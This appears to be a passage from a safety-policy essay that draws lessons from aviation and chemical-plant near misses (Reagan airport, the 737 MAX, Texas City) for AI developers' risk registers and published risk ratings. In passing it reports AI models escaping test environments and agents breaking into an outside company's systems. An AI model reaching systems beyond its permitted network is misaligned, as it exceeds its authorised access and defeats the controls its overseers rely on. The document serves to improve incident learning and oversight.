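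Radar data also showed that helicopters often broke the height limit. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 of 523 flights in a 13-month period exceeded it at least once. Nobody worked this out until after the accident. The FAA had not used the data to check for this, and the Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data. Helicopter operators seldom learned that they had triggered an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, but one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

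In May 2013, years before the collision, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers in the airport's tower then formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the runway 33 approach. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. In 2022 the group suggested marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA declined because its charts used that term only for hazards on the ground.

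The NTSB could not obtain any record of the requests to move the route or of any replies. The FAA was supposed to review its helicopter charts every year, but it could not produce documentation of those reviews for Washington either. The near miss had led people to identify a hazard and propose a control, but left no record of a decision on the proposal that a later reviewer could question.

Fear of reporting was part of the problem, though probably not the main part. A former quality control specialist at the tower told investigators that managers discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns. But controllers said they felt comfortable using the voluntary system, and they filed 520 reports through it in under 13 years. The FAA had plenty of evidence but lacked a process that reliably turned it into a decision about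 the route.

The loop's failure was one of several causes. The NTSB also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep visual separation, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter errors. But the controllers' proposal would have removed the conflict whatever the crew did that night. The FAA deleted this section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision and almost 12 years after the near miss that prompted the proposal.

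The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends, among other things, an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. The last resembles the duty Part 5 already places on airlines. Price points out that the FAA's guidance for its own air traffic organisation had no matching requirement to share hazard information with outsiders.

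### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Nobody had produced an estimate for Reagan airport that would have forced a decision, but the regulator did have an alarming one for the Boeing 737 MAX.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led the aircraft's flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The same fault had caused a near miss on the aircraft's previous flight, the evening before. That crew regained control by switching off the electric trim, the motor that the software used to push the nose down, and flew on to Jakarta. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the crew did not record in the maintenance log that a stall warning had continued through the flight or that they had switched off the trim. Engineers therefore worked on less serious symptoms, and the next crew took off in the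 morning without learning of the hazard or how the previous crew had survived it.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines on how pilots should respond if the nose pitched down in this way. Boeing began work on new software. By early December the FAA had estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's assumed 45-year life, an average of one every three years. The estimate became public a year later, at a congressional hearing.

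The FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The decision was not obviously careless, because the estimate covered the risk over decades, the fleet was still small, and pilots now had instructions. But those instructions were the only control in the meantime, and the decision assumed that crews could follow them within seconds, amid several other alarms.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew had switched off the electric trim, as the directive instructed, but could not regain control. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after China, the European Union and many other authorities had done so.

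The FAA had in effect rescored the risk within about five weeks of the first crash, which is fairly quick. The weakness was in what action the score required. A regulator or company that has not decided beforehand which level of risk means stopping can assign a high score and still continue. A useful register entry would have included the assumption about pilots, a test of it, and the action to follow if crews failed.

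At the time, US law did not require aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems. The FAA extended Part 5, its rule on these systems, to them in 2024, and existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. Part 5 also requires companies that both design and build an aircraft to send the FAA a summary of confidential employee reports every six months.

### What carries over to AI developers

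Aviation's statistics depend on large numbers of similar events. Reagan airport handled 944,179 commercial operations in 39 months on the same few runways, so analysts could calculate meaningful rates even for quite rare encounters. AI developers also have many events to study, as Anthropic's transcript search shows, but the events are less alike. A near miss involving one model may be a poor guide to a successor with different training and tools.

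A developer can reduce this problem by keeping separate entries for things that outlast a model, such as a test environment or an approval step. Evidence about whether a network block works remains useful when the model changes, unless the new model is much better at getting round the block. Estimates of how often a model attempts a given action should carry less weight after each release. In the gamma distribution calculation, the developer could divide both a and b by the same number, which keeps the old rate as a starting point but lets new evidence change it faster.

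Common event types should be easier to adopt. Wei and Heim note that by July 2025 there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, so counts from different companies are hard to compare. Based on the Reagan airport example, developers could start with something measurable. Aviation analysts can count how often aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other without deciding whether anyone was at fault. A developer could similarly count every test run that connects to an address outside the permitted network, and then judge how serious each one was. This count would have included the runs that led to Anthropic's incidents, whatever the model had inferred about its surroundings. The developer would also need to check for gaps in monitoring like the one below 900 feet, since a monitor that leaves out third-party evaluations can also produce a misleadingly low rate.

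The duty to notify others would suit AI testing well. It would help with misconfigurations that developers find later, since other customers of the same supplier may have the same ones. It would not have prevented the break-ins by Anthropic's models, because neither company knew of the open connection.

Protecting people who report mistakes matters in a slightly different way for AI developers than for airlines. An airline needs pilots to explain mistakes that its recorders may not capture. An AI developer already has a transcript of much of what its model did, but it still depends on staff to admit that they left a connection open, approved a request without reading it or dismissed a correct warning. Those admissions show that a control is weaker than recorded in the risk register, and staff are unlikely to volunteer them if the same report is used in their performance reviews.

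No organisation collects incident reports for AI in the way NASA does for aviation. Wei and Heim find that the existing public databases of AI incidents lack industry support and often lack the detail needed to learn from an event. An independent collector could remove names and company details before sharing reports, as NASA does, but readers might still guess the source because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The collector would also have to withhold more than NASA does. Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which organisations need to share to learn from them, from security vulnerabilities, which can be dangerous to publish. A model's escape from a test environment may involve both, so the collector might need to tell other developers which control failed before it was safe to tell the public how it failed.

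## How process safety connects near misses to hazard studies

The FAA requires an airline to reassess a risk when a control proves ineffective, but it doesn't explicitly require the new assessment to cite the events that prompted it. A US rule for chemical plants comes closer to doing so, by requiring a plant's hazard study to address earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, including those that hurt nobody.

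The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, issued the rule. In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA then investigated American producers and users of the chemical and found that its general standards did not specifically cover process hazards or protect workers from large chemical releases (OSHA, 1992).

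### One row of a hazard study

The chemical industry's nearest equivalent to a risk register is the process hazard analysis, in which a team examines what could go wrong in a process and what would prevent it. OSHA accepts several methods, and one of the best known is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP.

In a HAZOP, the team divides the plant into parts and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the conditions in each part. This produces deviations such as "no flow" and "more pressure". For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. If the causes and consequences are significant and the safeguards inadequate, it recommends an action, as *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) explains. That report, by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), concerns an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City.

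The illustrative row below was written with hindsight for the tower where that accident began. The blowdown drum listed there is a vessel meant to catch whatever the unit's relief valves release. Its stack was open to the air.

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Part of the process | Raffinate splitter, a tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones |
| Deviation | More level (too much liquid in the tower) |
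| Causes | Liquid flows in while the outlet is shut; the level gauge gives a false reading |
| Consequences | Relief valves open; flammable liquid fills the blowdown drum and escapes from the stack; the vapour ignites |
| Safeguards | Level gauge; high-level alarm; operators following the startup procedure |
| Previous incidents | 12 February 1994: another tower in the unit overfilled and released vapour through the same stack |
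| Recommendation | Add an automatic shutdown for high level; send releases to a flare, which burns them |
| Owner and deadline | Unit superintendent; before the next startup |

This row has no score. OSHA requires only a qualitative evaluation of how a failure of controls could affect workers, so a team doesn't have to multiply likelihood by severity. The listed safeguards are equivalent to the assumptions stated in a risk register entry. OSHA doesn't prescribe a column for previous incidents, so a team may discuss them in a separate list, which makes it easier to mention an incident without changing any row.

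### The paper trail in OSHA's rule

OSHA's rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* covers near misses, though it never uses the term. Employers must investigate every incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one. The investigation must start within 48 hours, and the team must include someone who knows the process. Its report must give the date of the incident, the factors that contributed and any recommendations. The employer must then resolve the recommendations and document how it did so.

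The hazard analysis must identify any previous incident "which had a likely potential for catastrophic consequences in the workplace". It must also cover human factors, the siting of the facility and the consequences of failed controls. The team doing the analysis must include at least one employee with experience of that process. The employer must document the resolution of each recommendation and set a schedule for the work. At least every five years, a similar team must update and revalidate the analysis so that it matches the current process.

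Together these duties produce records that let an auditor trace how an employer responded to a near miss. If a relief valve lifts and a flammable cloud disperses without igniting, there should be an incident report, a record of what the employer did about each of its recommendations, a mention of the event in the next revalidation, and a record of any action that resulted from the revalidation. The employer must also audit its compliance every three years, and employees and their representatives have a right to see the hazard analyses.

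A near miss can go unreported if a manager decides that it could not reasonably have become a catastrophe. Even a reported one may not change the hazard analysis, because the section on investigations does not require anyone to update the analysis. A plant can close every recommendation and leave the relevant row unchanged until the next revalidation. If incidents are spread evenly over a five-year cycle, the average delay until revalidation is two and a half years, and some delays are almost five.

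The retention periods make this worse, because employers must keep hazard analyses for the life of the process but incident reports for only five years. If an incident happens just after one revalidation, the five years will end at about the time of the next, and the report could be gone if that revalidation is late. The team doing the revalidation after that would have to rely on what earlier teams chose to record.

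### Eight releases at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City restarted a unit that makes components for petrol. They pumped liquid into the raffinate splitter for several hours while none flowed out of the bottom. By 1.04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves then opened, the blowdown drum overflowed, and flammable liquid shot out of the stack. The explosions and fires at 1.20 p.m. killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers, the nearest of which stood 121 feet from the unit.

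The CSB found eight serious incidents involving the same blowdown drum in the previous 11 years. BP had run the refinery since its 1999 merger with Amoco, the previous owner.

| Date | What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 1994 | A 115-foot tower overfills; vapour escapes from the stack | Safety investigation |
| 17 February 1994 | Leaking relief valves release vapour | Included in the same investigation |
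| 27 February 1994 | Relief valves open five or six times in four hours; a large cloud forms near the ground | Recorded as an environmental event |
| 8 May 1995 | A vent valve stays open for over 20 hours | Environmental investigation |
| 4 October 1998 | The stack catches fire in a storm | No investigation or database record |
| 16 January 1999 | Liquid overflows into the sewer; a vapour cloud forms | No safety or environmental report |
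| 23 July 2000 | The stack catches fire and burns into a third day | No investigation or database record |
| 25 March 2004 | Relief valves lift after a power cut; a cloud forms near the ground | Recorded as an environmental event |

The CSB's report gives the number of investigated incidents as three in one place and two in another, probably because Amoco investigated the 1995 release only as an environmental matter. On either count, the company did no safety investigation of most of the eight events, and three of them were not in any company database.

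A team carried out a HAZOP of the unit in 1993, and other teams revalidated it in 1998 and 2003. The 1998 revalidation did not address the two incidents from February 1994, even though Amoco had investigated them and a report existed. The 2003 revalidation did not address the January 1999 release, which had no report, so the team would have had to read the unit's logbook or ask the operators to find out about it. A required field for past incidents might have fixed the omission in 1998, but fixing the one in 2003 required better records.

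The 1994 investigation also shows that listing an incident is not enough. Four of its nine actions were never completed. Two of the nine called for reviews of the blowdown system's adequacy and operation, and these were never signed off either. Amoco did not change the drum or the stack as a result.

After the 2004 release, BP's environmental staff calculated that total emissions would have been under 150 pounds if the unit had been connected to a flare. The actual release included 4,015 pounds of hexane alone. The calculation showed how much a flare would help, but BP made it to account for pollution, and no safety review of the drum followed.

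The splitter itself had also shown repeated warning signs. In 15 of the 19 startups before the accident, the liquid rose above the range of the level gauge, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The CSB counts these startups as near misses. BP had a computer program to flag operation outside safe limits, but BP had not set an upper limit for the level in this tower or activated the feature that reported breaches to managers. Staff probably came to see a level above the gauge's range as normal during startup, much as NASA came to see foam loss as normal.

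The hazard analyses did not correct this impression. The 1993 team listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a separate review of the relief system cited them as a reason to think overfilling was not credible. But the refinery did not designate them as safety-critical, and the CSB found no record of work on the level gauge in the five years before the accident. On the day of the accident, the gauge gave false readings, the high-level alarm failed and the sight glass was too dirty to read. In risk register terms, the low rating assumed that a control worked, but nobody was checking it.

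Managers knew in general terms that the site was dangerous. A business plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" and that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. The refinery had been slow to act on more specific findings for years. In 2001, auditors found that 9 per cent of hazard analysis recommendations were still open, some of them from 1993. By the end of 2004, the site had resolved only a third of the actions from its incident investigations.

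### Why refineries count barrier failures

In 2004 BP's Texas City refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, nearly a third of the average for oil refineries. Three people died in accidents there that year, but the rate excludes deaths. It mostly reflects common injuries, such as those from slips and falls, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. BP's executives considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

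The CSB recommended new indicators of process safety, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published a standard, API RP 754, that divides such indicators into four tiers. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for nationwide public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside individual plants. The last column below lists suggestions for what an AI developer might count instead.

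| Tier | What a refinery counts | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a high threshold | A model causes serious harm outside the company |
| 2 | Smaller releases with lesser consequences | A model enters an outside system but does little harm |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a breach of a safe operating limit | A test run tries to reach an outside system and the last control stops it |
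| 4 | Weaknesses in upkeep and management, such as overdue inspections or actions | Missed isolation checks; overdue decisions on near misses |

Plants count events in the lower tiers because they are more common than disasters and happen earlier. Suppose an overfilled tower explodes only if the gauge, the alarm and the operators' response all fail, and each fails independently one time in ten. If a plant overfills a tower 20 times a year, it would have an explosion once every 50 years on average. But the gauge would fail about twice a year, often enough for staff to notice that something is wrong.

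The expected 50 years between explosions assumes that the gauge and the alarm fail independently. If poor maintenance disables both together, the expected time falls to five years. Separate counts of gauge failures and alarm failures would be the same in both cases. A plant therefore needs to record which barriers failed at the same time, as the US nuclear regulator does when it analyses precursors.

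Counting breaches also depends on someone having defined the barrier. The 15 startups with a high level would belong in Tier 3, but BP had set no upper limit for the level in the tower, so a count of breaches would have been zero. Tier 3 and 4 figures would best show whether a hazard study is out of date, but outsiders are least likely to see them because they stay inside the plant.

### How much companies learn from incidents

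Texas City could have been unusually bad. Studies of ordinary companies suggest that many of its problems are common, though usually with milder results.

*Methodology for Assessing Learning from Incidents* (Jacobsson, 2011) examines more than 1,900 incident reports from six Swedish companies in industries such as petrochemicals, paper and food, covering at least two years at each. It scores each report on five steps: reporting, analysis, decision, implementation and follow-up. *Learning from incidents* (Jacobsson, Ek and Akselsson) also describes this method. The companies were often fairly ineffective at learning from incidents, particularly in analysis and follow-up, though they differed widely.

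The companies also differed in how much they reported. One chemical company with 115 technical employees recorded 270 incidents in 2008, or 2.3 per employee. An energy producer with 100 employees recorded ten, or 0.1 per employee. Some of this 23-fold difference may be due to the hazards of the work, since Jacobsson rated the chemical plant's risk as high and the energy producer's as medium. But people at the chemical company were probably also more willing to report incidents.

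A second method compares what a company learned from an incident with what it could have learned. *Method for evaluating learning from incidents* (Jacobsson, Ek and Akselsson, 2011) rates this by "level of learning", with a repair to one machine ranking below a lasting change across the whole site. Jacobsson and researchers at the European Commission also studied learning from 653 major accidents in 20 countries, drawn from a database of sites covered by the Seveso Directive, the EU's law on major chemical hazards. From this research, Jacobsson concluded that companies often learned much less than they could have.

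These scores involve a lot of judgement. Jacobsson scored all the Swedish reports himself, although a second researcher checked the accident database. He also accepts that a well-kept incident file shows good conditions for learning but does not prove that anyone learned.

Akselsson, Jacobsson and colleagues found that reports contain too little information, analyses are very shallow, companies fix problems only where they occurred, and the fixes are late and weak. Learning was strongly correlated with trust among staff. The correlation doesn't establish whether trust leads people to report more or whether seeing their reports acted on makes them trust the company.

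At BP, a lesson from one refinery did not reach another. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion at Texas City, staff at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a distillation tower during a startup. The outlet was closed and a newly installed level gauge had failed. Flames shot out of two furnaces.

*Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents* (Drupsteen-Sint, 2014) examined where learning from incidents stops. An online survey of the Dutch Society for Safety Science drew 649 responses, a rate of about 30 per cent. The analysis used 303 complete responses from safety professionals in seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. For each of 11 steps in learning from incidents, respondents said whether their organisation had formally arranged it and how well it worked in practice. Interviews at three companies supplemented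 the survey.

The main bottlenecks were planning actions and evaluating them afterwards, so many organisations made little use of what their investigations had found. In later focus groups of about ten people at each of seven organisations, participants gave as reasons a lack of time, knowledge and urgency, fear of negative consequences, and fixed beliefs. Safety professionals may judge managers' follow-up more harshly than their own investigations, which could help to explain why analysis came out better in the Dutch survey than in the Swedish files.

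Both studies found weaknesses in the final step, checking whether an action worked. This is the easiest step to skip, because the incident is old by then and the action looks complete. But *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from ESReDA, a European association for safety and reliability research, warns that learning is not effective unless an organisation completes every step. If each of five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, only about 33 per cent of incidents (0.8⁵) get through all of them.

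Both studies measured learning broadly and did not set out to count how often an incident led to a changed hazard analysis, so the 33 per cent is not an estimate of that rate. Still, it is reasonable to expect that an organisation that rarely checks its repairs will also rarely return to the hazard study.

### What an AI developer could adopt

The duty to address previous incidents is the easiest part of process safety for AI developers to copy. Each entry in a developer's risk register could have a mandatory field listing relevant incidents and near misses, with a date and a disposition for each. An owner who found none would have to write "none found" and name the records searched. Naming the records matters because some may be incomplete. At Texas City, a search of the incident databases would have missed three of the eight events. A developer's search should cover bug trackers, evaluation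 transcripts, suppliers' reports and the runs that its routine monitoring leaves out.

The field should also record what each event showed about the controls. The 1998 team would have learned very little from "Vapour release, February 1994". An entry such as "Blocked pumps let a tower overfill while a faulty gauge misled operators" would have given them reason to doubt the level instruments that the study listed as a safeguard. For an AI developer, "model reached an outside address because nobody had checked the network block" is likewise more useful than "sandbox issue".

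Counts of barrier failures would suit AI developers too. A developer could record how often per run a network block stopped a connection, how often a reviewer approved a harmful test request, and how often two controls failed together. As at Texas City, somebody has to define the limit first, because a developer cannot count breaches if it has never stated which addresses a test may contact.

For a developer, revalidation would mean checking that a register entry still describes the company's current models, tools and users, and that each listed control still works. Including someone who operates the system daily would help, since they may know about near misses that nobody entered in a database.

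The five-year interval between full reviews doesn't transfer to AI development. A distillation tower may run for decades with much the same equipment. Before a plant changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, a separate OSHA rule requires it to consider the effect on safety. This makes the long interval more tolerable, because many of the changes that would make the hazard study wrong should already have prompted their own review.

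An AI developer changes the equivalent of the tower every few weeks. Anthropic's releases between June and September 2026 came about 35 days apart, a pace that would produce roughly 50 releases in a five-year review cycle. A hazard study completed in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would not be due for review until late 2026. With three qualifying events a month, 180 would accumulate between reviews.

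Developers should therefore adopt the duty to review changes as well as the duty to revalidate. A new model, a new tool or wider access to live systems would trigger a review of every register entry that depends on it, and a full revalidation every few months would catch what those reviews missed. Staffing changes should also trigger a review, because halving the number of people who review an agent's requests changes the controls in the register even if the model stays the same. OSHA's rule does not cover reorganisations or budget cuts, although the CSB thinks they made the explosion more likely, and as of March 2025 OSHA had not adopted the CSB's recommendation to add them.

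Developers should also keep incident reports for longer than OSHA requires, and for at least as long as the register entries that cite them. Storage is cheap, and a near miss on a retired model may be the only evidence about a control that the model's successors still rely on.

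## Whether test results changed developers' published risk ratings

Anthropic and OpenAI have raised published risk ratings because of test results. Most of these changes appeared on the day a model came out, because developers test each new model before release and publish the rating with it. An AI developer therefore reconsiders its main ratings every few weeks, at least for the risks it has chosen to track, whereas a chemical plant may go years before revalidating its hazard study.

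OpenAI rates a model's capability in each domain as below High, High or Critical. These levels resemble the inherent risk in a register entry because they leave safeguards out. Anthropic's risk reports instead rate the risk that remains after safeguards, with labels such as "very low" and "low", so they are closer to residual risk. Until 2026, Anthropic mainly published an AI Safety Level (ASL) for each model, which is the set of protections the model had to have.

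| Published | Finding | Rating before | Rating after | Stated reason | Visible lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 improves on tests of weapons-related knowledge | ASL-2 | ASL-3 | Anthropic could not clearly rule out the capability | None; published at release |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent might help novices cause biological harm | Below High | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution | None; published at release |
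| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex might have High cyber capability | Below High | High in cyber | Precaution | None; published at release |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview probably crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Unchanged | Safeguards limit the risk | None; published in the system card |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers | Below the threshold for novel weapons | Unchanged, with extra protections | The model falls short of replacing scarce experts | None; published at release |
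| 14 August 2026 | Tests no longer register gains in AI research ability | "Very low" | "Low", with less confidence | Tests are saturated | 30 days after the coverage date |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical cyber capability | High for earlier models | Critical | The model crosses the threshold | 25 days after OpenAI's first warning |

Companies seldom give the date of the decisive test result, so it is hard to tell from a rating published on release day how long they took to reflect that result in the rating. Astra is the exception. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release for this reason. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, and began a limited rollout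 two days later.

OpenAI published a provisional assessment, then tightened its controls before settling on a final rating. Its framework requires safeguards before deployment for a High model but during development for a Critical one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the strengthened controls. The tests may not have been the only reason for these steps, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

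### Raising a rating as a precaution

In three of these cases, the developer raised the rating without showing that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) takes the same approach to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for every earlier model.

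A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose safeguards cost a developer 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them causes expected harm worth 20 units. If p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, the safeguards are worth having when 20p is greater than 1, which means p is above 5 per cent. A developer that waited for proof, say until p reached 90 per cent, would leave the model unprotected over most of the range where safeguards are worth having. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that safeguards remove all of the harm, which they rarely do. But the threshold for precaution will be low whenever the harm is much larger than the cost.

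However, the rating then does not show how sure the developer is. "High" can mean that the company suspects a capability or has demonstrated one. If later tests raise the probability that the model has the capability from 6 per cent to 90 per cent, the published rating stays the same. Publishing a confidence level next to the rating would show the difference.

A precautionary rating also needs to be checked later, because the tests or safeguards may improve. In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, Anthropic warned that their effectiveness might change and committed to monitoring whether the report's main points still held. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework allows the company to reassess a model when new data appear. That permission does not require the company to update its rating.

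### Findings that changed the controls but not the rating

An important finding does not always change the published rating. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for known chemical and biological weapons, concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. *CB Threat Models* and *Section 2*, two sets of public notes on the Mythos Preview system card, record that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed this threshold. The model could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic still called the risk "very low but not negligible", the same label it had given the category in February.

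If the safeguards work, the residual risk can stay low even though the inherent risk rose, because filters, access controls and other protections keep the capability from causing harm. But the rating then depends heavily on those protections, and Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters had not covered all the models' traffic for 11 months.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but introduced protections for them anyway, according to gentic.news. Someone tracking only the published thresholds would have missed these protections. In the same article, gentic.news argues that thresholds requiring positive proof are biased towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would make uncertainty count in favour of caution. Anthropic's extra protections partly answer this objection, but no rule required the company to introduce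 them.

Anthropic again concluded that its model, Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, could not take the place of highly specialised weapons experts, and this decision also relied on a small number of people. In an independent assessment of the public evidence, MCNAIR points out that most of the case depended on the model's failures of judgement and technical guidance in exercises with human testers. These exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A small panel is understandable because few people are qualified to do this work, but replacing one or two experts could plausibly change the conclusion.

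At least one of Anthropic's system cards has a section on how its biological test results affect the analysis in the latest risk report. If every system card had such a section for every risk category, readers could see which rating each finding related to and whether the finding changed it.

### What happens when models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Suppose a model that cannot replace AI researchers scores 97 per cent on a test, and one that can replace them scores 98 per cent. Either score is almost no evidence of whether a new model can replace researchers. If the developer thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it could before the test, its estimate should still be about 10 per cent afterwards.

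Early dangerous-capability tests were most useful for ruling out capabilities. A model that failed simple research tasks clearly could not automate research, so a low score justified a low risk rating. A high score doesn't show that a model can automate research, because real research involves much more than the test includes. As models pass the tests, the developer loses its strongest evidence of safety without gaining proof of danger. The register entry should then show lower confidence, and perhaps a higher risk rating too if each new model is usually more capable than the last.

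Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from automated research and development "very low" and called Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to automate the necessary work. This is the risk that AI systems speed up technical progress, including in AI itself, faster than people can manage. In August, the company said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability, according to Axios.

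In the February report, the summary table rated the risk from automated research "very low", but a sentence beneath it described the risks in all four categories as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as staying at "low", which matches the February sentence but is one step higher than the rating in the table. A dated changelog for ratings, like the one Anthropic keeps for its policy, would show whether the rating rose.

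Anthropic has begun to replace the saturated tests. One new test, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff encountered and solved. It leaves out problems that Mythos Preview already handles reliably. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, gives the scores as 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

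That published mark is useful because readers can see what result would count against the current rating. But a difference of a few points probably means little, since Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview. The test also covers only one part of research, finding the cause of a known problem, and a model might speed up the rest while scoring well below 85.

### METR's review of the February rating

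The tests were saturated, so Anthropic's February rating on automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed that part of the risk report in May 2026 and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating.

METR objected that the survey had too few participants, coarse answer options and a framing that made the replies hard to interpret. METR had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It said that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and that Anthropic had miscounted by treating one missing answer as a "no".

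In a survey of 16 people, each answer is just over 6 per cent of the total. Even if all 16 had answered "no", the result would be compatible with about 17 per cent of a much larger staff answering "yes", since a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about one time in 20 (0.83¹⁶). Besides this sampling error, employees can be wrong about what a model can do, and surveying more of them would not correct a mistake they share.

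METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. If METR had relied only on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed with the rating.

METR published two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that allowed for revisions Anthropic planned to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) no longer includes the objection to how Anthropic had presented its evidence, but it still includes the criticism about acceleration before full automation. Outside review therefore led Anthropic to plan corrections to a published risk assessment, but the rating did not change. This is still useful for a risk register, because the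 reasons for the rating changed and anyone reopening the entry later would know not to rely on the survey.

METR also recommended larger surveys, finer answer options and evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. CoBench looks like evidence of that kind. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10 per cent still came from one interview.

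### When the thresholds themselves change

Readers can miss a change in a developer's rating scale when the rating itself stays the same. If a developer changes the threshold between "not crossed" and "crossed", two models with the same test results may receive different ratings. Anthropic's revisions are unusually easy to follow because it records them in a dated changelog with reasons.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
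|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Reaching an early level of autonomous replication leads to more evaluation, no longer to stricter safeguards | Models at this level would not need ASL-3 protections |
| 31 March 2025 | One AI research threshold becomes two: automating entry-level research, and dramatic acceleration | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| 2 April 2026 | "Doubling the rate of progress" means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
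| 26 May 2026 | A new definition of the novel weapons threshold | To match the threat of concern more closely |
| 8 July 2026 | AI-driven acceleration does not count if overall progress stays constant or slows | Progress might then continue at the same pace without accelerating |

The stated reasons for the 2026 changes do not include a particular test result, but the changes followed difficulties with testing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no separate entry-level threshold.

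A model crosses the remaining AI research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means achieving two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year.

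The July change matters when other sources of progress slow down. Suppose human researchers and new computing power alone would deliver only a threefold improvement in a year, and AI systems double that rate. The total is 3 × 3 = ninefold, the same as before. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the slowdown and the AI speedup may keep cancelling out. This is a fair reading of a threshold that the company intends as a sign of runaway progress. But AI would already be responsible for half of the progress, and a company that relied so heavily on AI systems for its research would have good reason to reassess the risk that those systems are misaligned.

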